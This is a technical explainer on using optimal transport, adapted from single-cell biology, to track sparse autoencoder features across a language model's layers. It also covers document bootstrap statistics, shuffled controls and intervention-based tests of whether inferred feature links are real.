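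Biologists can also check the method by predicting a sample they left out. A talk abstract from Simon Fraser University reports that transport accurately predicted the distribution of cells at time points held out of the reprogramming data. This check can catch some errors. If two cells at 0 and 1 swap places by travelling through the middle, a sample taken halfway shows both near 0.5, while the plan predicts one at 0 and one at 1. But a round cloud of cells looks the same at every moment as it turns, so no intermediate sample can reveal the movement. *Feedback circuits are numerous in embryonic gene regulatory networks*, which applies Waddington-OT to sea urchin embryos, also warns that the inferred paths become much less reliable when time points are too far apart. Biologists can shorten the gaps by sampling more often, but a trained network has a fixed number of layers.

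### What snapshots can't determine

Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, worked out why even perfect snapshots leave the movement of cells undetermined. They start from a conservation law. In each small region of gene-expression space, the density of cells $c$ changes because cells flow in or out with average velocity $v$, or because cells appear or disappear at a rate $R$:

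$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot (c\,v) + R\,c$$

Adding any flow $u$ with $\nabla \cdot (c\,u) = 0$ to $v$ leaves the density unchanged. The rotating round cloud is an example of such a flow. Weinreb and colleagues identify four sources of ambiguity, and each has a plausible counterpart between layers:

| Source of ambiguity | In cells | Between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and exit | Cells divide, die or migrate | Latents gain or lose energy, or attention brings in information from other tokens |
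| Net flow hides individual paths | Opposite flows cancel out | Two groups exchange members while their masses stay the same |
| Rotation | Gene expression oscillates | A layer rotates the cloud or swaps two tokens |
| Hidden variables | Sequencing misses a property that affects a cell's fate | The SAE fails to reconstruct part of the stream |

A unique answer therefore requires assumptions. Weinreb and colleagues assume that a cell's measured state determines the probabilities of its future states, that there are no oscillations, and that they know roughly where cells enter and leave and how random their movement is. Their method solves a diffusion equation and doesn't use optimal transport. On simulated cells that drift towards one of two fates, its predictions correlated with the truth at 0.96 or better. When the parameters were wrong by a factor of five, the correlation for the order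 of events stayed above 0.93, but the correlation for fates fell as low as 0.77. In a simulation where oscillating genes decided the fate, the method could identify cells that had already committed but couldn't predict the fates of the others.

Predictions of cell fate can be accurate in real tissue. For mouse blood-forming cells, the predicted fates correlated at 0.91 with earlier experiments after Weinreb and colleagues excluded one cell population whose fate later studies had disputed. They could know this only because other researchers had followed the cells' descendants directly.

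Forrow and Schiebinger looked at which kinds of branching cause transport to fail. In their simulations, it worked well when one cluster of cells split in two. It made more errors when clusters with different ancestors converged, especially in predicting ancestors. It also failed when descendants drifted closer to cells that weren't their ancestors. A small invented case shows why this last error is hard to notice. Let clusters A and B start at 0 and 4 with equal masses. A splits evenly into clusters at −2 and 3, and B into clusters at 1 and 6:

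| | A's descendants | B's descendants | Mean squared move |
|---|---|---|---|
| True history | −2 and 3 | 1 and 6 | 6.5 |
| Cheapest plan | −2 and 1 | 3 and 6 | 2.5 |

The plan correctly shows two even splits, but it swaps a branch of A with a branch of B. For concept groups, it would give the right number of splits but link them to the wrong concepts. The receiver's fractions wouldn't show the error, because each later cluster gets all its mass from one source.

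Forrow and Schiebinger address this problem by adding information about ancestry. Cells can carry DNA barcodes that mutate as they divide, so shared mutations indicate shared ancestors. Their method, LineageOT, first moves related cells in the later sample closer together, towards an estimate of where their ancestors were, and then computes the transport plan. They tested it on the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete tree of cell divisions biologists know. For most of the 5,123 cells with full lineage labels, it predicted ancestors more accurately than plain transport did.

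Tokens can play a role similar to that of DNA barcodes between layers, and an activation cost already uses them this way. In the invented case, if latents for A and its true descendants fire on the same tokens, the activation cost would favour the true history even though the decoder directions favour the wrong one. Token positions need no reconstruction, unlike DNA barcodes, but they don't identify descent, so two latents that fire on the same tokens may still be causally unrelated. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, a review, similarly warns that paths inferred from snapshots of cells neither establish lineage nor predict how cells respond to an intervention, so they need experiments to back them up. Interpretability researchers can run such experiments far more easily, by changing a latent at one layer and measuring the response at the next.

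## Testing whether a link is real

A transport plan always contains links, so a researcher who finds "animals" dividing into "pets" and "wild animals" has to check whether the division is real. A statistical test checks whether the fractions of "animals" going to each group stay about the same with other documents, SAEs and settings. A causal test checks whether changing "animals" at one layer changes "pets" and "wild animals" at the next. Suvorikova and colleagues worked out the statistics for SAEs of a single layer, and Chang and colleagues tested transport links by intervening on networks. Neither team followed features from layer to layer, so both methods need adapting.

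### Resampling documents

Tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, so a thousand tokens from one story carry much less information than a thousand tokens from a thousand stories. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore count documents as their sample. For each document of $L$ tokens, they compute

$$U_j = \frac{1}{L}\sum_t h_j(t)^2, \qquad V_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_t h_k(t)^2, \qquad W_{jk} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_t h_j(t)\,h_k(t)$$

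where $j$ is a latent of the first SAE and $k$ a latent of the second. Averaging $U$ and $V$ over documents gives the energies and therefore the masses. Averaging $W$ as well gives the activation costs. The document bootstrap then estimates how much a transported fraction would vary with a different sample:

1. Compute the masses, costs, plan and fraction from all $N$ documents.
2. Draw $N$ documents at random from the same collection, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
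3. Recompute everything from this new sample, including the masses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and use the spread of the fractions to set the interval.

Step 3 matters because the same documents determine both the masses and the costs, so their errors are related. There is also a faster way, which uses calculus to estimate how much each document shifts the fraction. If $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these shifts, a 95% interval for one fraction is

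$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\, \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For 120 fractions tested together, a standard correction replaces 1.96 with about 3.5. Both methods require a positive $\varepsilon$, because an exact plan can change abruptly when the costs change slightly. They also assume that the researcher chose the links before looking at the test documents. Picking the largest of thousands of entries and testing it on the same documents would make chance links look significant.

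### Documents and seeds

The main experiment used five SAEs of TinyStories-1M and 768 stories on each of two topics. At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the average transport cost between SAEs was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families, which is the 2.6% difference mentioned earlier. Suvorikova and colleagues estimated its uncertainty in three ways:

| Source of variation | Difference | 95% interval |
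|---|---|---|
| Documents, with five fixed SAEs | 0.0264 | 0.0228 to 0.0300 |
| Seeds, with five SAEs | 0.0264 | 0.0159 to 0.0369 |
| Documents and seeds, with 20 SAEs | 0.0261 | 0.0217 to 0.0305 |

Leaving out one SAE at a time and measuring how much the average changes gives an interval for the variation across seeds. This interval is almost three times as wide as the bootstrap interval for documents. The bootstrap interval alone therefore describes these particular SAEs, and can be far too narrow for a claim about the network.

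To separate the effect of the masses from that of the costs, they also computed plans with the masses from one topic and the costs from the other. Let $K_{fa}$ be the average cost with masses from the family stories and costs from the animal stories, and similarly for the other combinations. The part due to the masses is

$$\Delta_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(K_{fa} - K_{aa}) + (K_{ff} - K_{af})\big]$$

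This averages the effect of switching the masses before and after switching the costs. The result at $\varepsilon = 0.30$ is the 64% share reported earlier. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the share is 56%. With equal masses for all latents, the difference falls to 0.0014 and its interval includes zero. So most of what this experiment detected depends on measuring mass by energy.

The result did not extend uniformly to larger models. With ten SAEs of 3,072 latents each for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the interval for the difference between topics included zero for all three models. A difference near zero can result from changes that nearly cancel. In five of the GPT-2 SAEs, the change in costs raised the total by 0.0027 and the change in masses lowered it by 0.0029.

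Totals can also hide which latents matter. In GPT-2, half of the energy belongs to 6–11 latents, which often fire on punctuation and function words. Across the larger dictionaries, such high-energy groups contribute only 16–29% of the transport cost, compared with 28–40% for the lowest-energy latents. A plan could therefore send most of its mass to stable counterparts even if most concepts of interest had poor matches. Testing each concept group separately avoids this problem.

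### When the intervals fail

In a simulation with ordinary documents, the 95% intervals contained the true values in 94.5–95.5% of trials. They did much worse in the simulation described earlier, where 0.5% of documents have a large effect on the masses:

| Documents in the sample | Intervals that contained all the true values |
|---|---|
| 64 | 27.5% |
| 256 | 72.0% |
| 1,024 | 92.5% |
| 4,096 | 93.5% |

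The first two figures almost equal the probability that a sample contains at least one of the rare documents, which is 27% for 64 documents and 72% for 256. The bootstrap can't detect this problem because it only resamples documents already in the sample. To have a 95% chance of including a type of document with frequency $p$, a researcher needs about $3/p$ documents, or 600 here. That is a minimum, since one rare document gives a poor estimate of the effect of all such documents.

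Changing $\varepsilon$ can change the conclusion too. For the five GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents, the difference between topics was −0.0003 at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, with an interval that included zero. With the same documents and SAEs, it was 0.0056 at $\varepsilon = 0.30$, with an interval from 0.0007 to 0.0105. The larger $\varepsilon$ is less trustworthy, because it produces a plan between a GPT-2 SAE and itself that sends only about a third of the mass to the correct copies. In TinyStories-1M at $\varepsilon = 0.30$, comparing an SAE with itself gives a transport cost of about 0.38, although the exact cost is zero. Confidence intervals do not account for this error, so a researcher should check that a link appears over a range of $\varepsilon$ for which self-comparisons are accurate.

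### A version for two layers

The statistics for activation costs use only activations on shared tokens, so the same argument should apply when one SAE is trained on layer 5 and the other on layer 6. The intervals would still apply only to the chosen SAEs. With five SAEs for each layer, a researcher could compute 25 plans between the layers and compare them with the ten plans within each layer, which are the control for false splits described earlier.

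Latent 21 in an SAE trained with one seed doesn't correspond to latent 21 in an SAE trained with another. To repeat a test with new seeds and compare the results, the researcher needs a rule that defines "animals" in every SAE, such as all latents with at least half of their energy on a fixed list of animal words.

A further control is to break the pairing between the layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffled pairs of examples to calibrate similarity scores, because a network's width and depth can inflate the raw scores. For a transport plan, we could keep the layer 5 activations in order and exchange whole documents of equal length at layer 6. The energies stay the same, so the masses do too, but any relationship between what the two layers represent on a given document is gone. If latents behave similarly throughout a document, the activation similarity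 then becomes, on average,

$$\rho^{\text{shuffled}}_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j]\;\mathbb{E}[h_k]}{r_j\, r_k}$$

For two latents that each fire with constant strength on 1% of tokens, the similarity after the shuffle is 0.01, so almost any real similarity stands out. For the two unrelated latents in the earlier example, which fire on every token, it is 0.8 both before and after the shuffle, so the control would expose that false link. Exchanging documents rather than tokens also preserves position in the text, so two latents that merely fire at the start of every document don't score above the shuffled similarity.

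The experiments in *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which compare representations of text and video, use 1,000 shuffles. If $b$ of them score at least as well as the true pairing, the p-value is $(1+b)/1001$, which can't fall below about 0.001. Testing 200 concept groups together at the 5% level requires p-values as low as 0.00025, which take at least 3,999 shuffles. Each shuffle needs a new cost table and a new plan, but the network doesn't have to run again.

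Other designs preserve more of the data's structure. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) shifts one sequence of brain recordings in time relative to another, which keeps neighbouring moments together. Shifting activations by a few dozen tokens within a long document would keep the topic but break the match between tokens, so it could show whether two groups of features share more than a topic. For transport plans over several layers, a researcher can adapt the method in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which applies the same shuffle to every layer of a model. If layers 6 and 7 were shuffled this way and layer 5 were not, layers 6 and 7 would still match each other, but neither would match layer 5.

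Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so many links should easily beat a shuffled baseline. Passing this test rules out links that the masses alone produce, but not a split that comes from the dictionaries, so the transport plans within each layer are also needed.

### Matching by the effects of interventions

A stable link may still not be causal. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested 22 known features against their matched latents in a good SAE and a degraded one. Latents with a higher cosine similarity to their feature usually had more specific effects when removed, but the correlation was only 0.66. One latent in the degraded SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.92 but never fired when its feature was present on its own.

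Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, bases the transport plan on interventions from the start. It links the variables of a causal model to "sites" in the network. The causal model is a small program that a researcher thinks the network might implement, and a site can be one neuron, a block of coordinates or a whole layer's activation.

The basic operation is an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another. For example, a program that adds binary numbers by carrying digits could have the base input 1 + 0 and the source input 1 + 1, which produces a carry from the lowest digit. If we copy that carry into the base run, the program returns 3 instead of 1. We then run the network on both inputs and copy a site's activation from the source run into the base run. If the network also returns 3, the site behaves like the carry on this pair of inputs. If the site also held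 the lowest digit of the sum, the network would return 2, so the site would be too large.

PLOT uses separate collections of input pairs for fitting, calibration and testing:

1. On the fitting pairs, record how copying each variable changes the program's output and how copying each site changes the network's. The combined changes form an effect signature, $u_i$ for variable $i$ and $v_j$ for site $j$.
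2. Give every variable the same mass and every site the same mass, and set the cost to $\|u_i - v_j\|^2$. Compute the plan with entropic regularisation.
3. For each variable, keep the $K$ sites with the largest entries in its row and rescale these entries into weights $p_j$ that sum to one.
4. Build a "handle" that changes these sites together. If they are all in one layer, it replaces the base activation $x$ with

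$$x + \lambda \sum_{j} p_j\, W_j\big(s_j^{\text{source}} - s_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $s_j$ holds the site's coordinates, $W_j$ maps them back into the layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

5. Choose $K$, $\lambda$ and the other settings that work best on the calibration pairs.
6. On the test pairs, measure how often the network's output after the intervention agrees with the program's. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

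Effect signatures resemble the causal cost between latents. The last two steps are the important addition, because the transport plan only gives candidate sites, and new interventions then test whether they work.

A balanced transport plan can be right about one variable and completely wrong about another. Chang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions such as "What color is the sky?" and matched its 26 layers to a program with two variables, the position of the correct answer and the letter next to it. With these numbers, a balanced plan must spread each variable over at least 13 layers, even if most of them are irrelevant. For each variable, they took the six layers with the most mass and kept the one that did best in calibration. For the answer's position, the balanced plan led to layer 6 in all five runs, with an accuracy of zero. One-sided unbalanced transport, which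 can leave layers unmatched, led to layer 17 or 19, with accuracies of 0.69–0.78. For the answer's letter, both methods led to layer 24, with accuracies of 0.965–0.985.

### Three tasks

Chang and colleagues compared PLOT with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of a layer's coordinates so that copying a few rotated coordinates has the desired effect. DAS is accurate but has to search every layer. PLOT can find the layer first, so that DAS only has to learn the rotation for that layer.

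The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The second was to add 4-bit numbers with a small recurrent network, and the third was the multiple-choice task with Gemma. These are the average test accuracies and running times, using PLOT's best standard version for each task:

| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | Full DAS |
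|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.993 in 3.9 s | – | 0.997 in 184 s |
| Addition | 0.936 in 20.4 s | 0.991 in 15.2 s | 0.991 in 54.7 s |
| Multiple choice | 0.861 in 67.5 min | 0.875 in 25.3 min | 0.896 in 509.6 min |

Guiding DAS made it 3.6 times faster on addition with no loss of accuracy, and 20 times faster on multiple choice with a loss of about 2 percentage points. PLOT's own handles were 3.5 points below full DAS on Gemma. They worked best when PLOT chose a layer first and then divided it along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most.

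These results support using interventions to find sites more than they support transport itself. On Gemma, Chang and colleagues replaced the transport plan with cosine similarities between the same signatures. In the version that uses the layer's original coordinates, accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.800, but run time also fell, from 49 minutes to 16. Scoring each site directly by its intervention accuracy gave 0.853 in 24 minutes. A different signature raised the transport version's accuracy to 0.862, so the choice of signature mattered about as much as the matching method. A separate method that learns which principal components to copy reached 0.857 in 15 minutes, almost the same accuracy as PLOT's best standard result.

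High accuracy can also be misleading, because an intervention that does nothing scores perfectly on pairs where the variable has the same value in both inputs. For equality, Chang and colleagues therefore report separate results for pairs where the variable changes, and for addition they give the two kinds of pair equal weight in the average. On Gemma they tested only pairs where the variable changes, so the results don't show whether the handles have unwanted effects when it stays the same. The Gemma search also allowed strengths up to 30 with at most five sites, so a handle could change a site much more than a complete copy would.

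*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex maps between a program and a network reach almost perfect interchange accuracy even when the network can't do the task. PLOT's direct handles use fixed coordinates and search only a few settings, so they are much less able to create a match than a complex learned map is.

PLOT links a network to a program that the researcher has to write in advance. It doesn't link the features of one layer to those of the next. Chang and colleagues propose applying PLOT to interpretable features, including the nodes of attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output. That would bring it closer to tracking concepts across layers.

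### A proposed test of a split

The test proposed below combines parts of these methods. None of the studies it draws on has applied it to a split between layers found using a transport plan.

Suppose a plan sends "animals" at layer 5 to "pets", "wild animals" and "recipes" at layer 6. The test would work as follows:

1. Choose the groups and compute the plan on one set of documents. Use new documents for everything else.
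2. Run the network normally and record each later group's energy $w(J)$, the sum of its latents' energies.
3. Remove the parent group $I$ by subtracting $\sum_{j \in I} h_j d_j$ from the stream at layer 5. The part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place.
4. Run the next layer on the altered stream, encode the result with the layer 6 SAE and record each group's new energy $w'(J)$.
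5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with control groups in place of "animals".

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) already uses steps 2 to 4 for single features in models of cells. The controls follow *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which compares removing selected features with removing random sets of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength.

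Controls for a split should have the same energy as the parent on the tokens where the later groups fire. A group about tax law might match "animals" in total energy but be inactive in every story about a dog, so removing it would change nothing there and any link would look strong by comparison. The match should use the energy of the whole vector removed, because latents that fire together can reinforce or cancel each other. Some controls should also have decoder directions similar to those of the later groups but little mass on the links being tested, to show whether the transport plan adds information beyond similarity.

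The invented results below show how a false branch would appear:

| Later group | Share of "animals" in the plan | Energy before | Energy after | Fall | Average fall with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pets | 45% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 80% | 10% |
| wild animals | 35% | 0.35 | 0.07 | 80% | 8% |
| recipes | 20% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 5% | 6% |

"Pets" and "wild animals" depend on "animals" much more than on the controls. "Recipes" doesn't, so its link to "animals" probably only absorbs surplus mass in the plan. Calling all three results significant together at the 5% level would require at least 59 controls, for the same reason that the shuffling test needs many shuffles.

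The drop in a later latent's energy when a parent is removed need not equal the plan's percentage. In a clean split, removing the parent eliminates both branches entirely, whether the plan divides its mass 60/40 or 90/10. The drop corresponds more closely to the receiver's fraction, but the two can still differ. If two parents each supply half of a later latent's activation on the same tokens, removing one halves the activation and lowers the energy by 75%.

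Many SAEs keep only the $k$ most active latents for each token, so removing "animals" can push a later latent just below the cutoff or let an unrelated one rise above it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that predictions of an intervention's effects improve greatly when they account for changes in which latents are kept. Recording the latents' scores before the cutoff would show whether a branch lost its input or just missed the cutoff.

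A small fall doesn't prove that a link is false, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing fifteen features for people's names together left GPT-2 correct on 98% of prompts, although individual features had measurable effects. Similarly, if the "animals" group omits several animal latents, "pets" may stay active when the group is removed. Repeating the test with a larger "animals" group would help check this.

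A large fall doesn't prove that layer 6 created the split either. If "animals" is a broad latent that only this layer 5 SAE learned, removing it would weaken both narrow groups anyway. This can be checked by encoding the altered layer 5 stream with other layer 5 SAEs. If some of them have separate latents for pets and wild animals, and both weaken as much as they do at layer 6, the split could have come from the choice of SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) makes a related comparison in an image model. It compares how the output changes when a feature from one SAE is removed with how it changes when the feature's match in another SAE of the same layer, or a combination of up to eight of that SAE's features, is removed instead.
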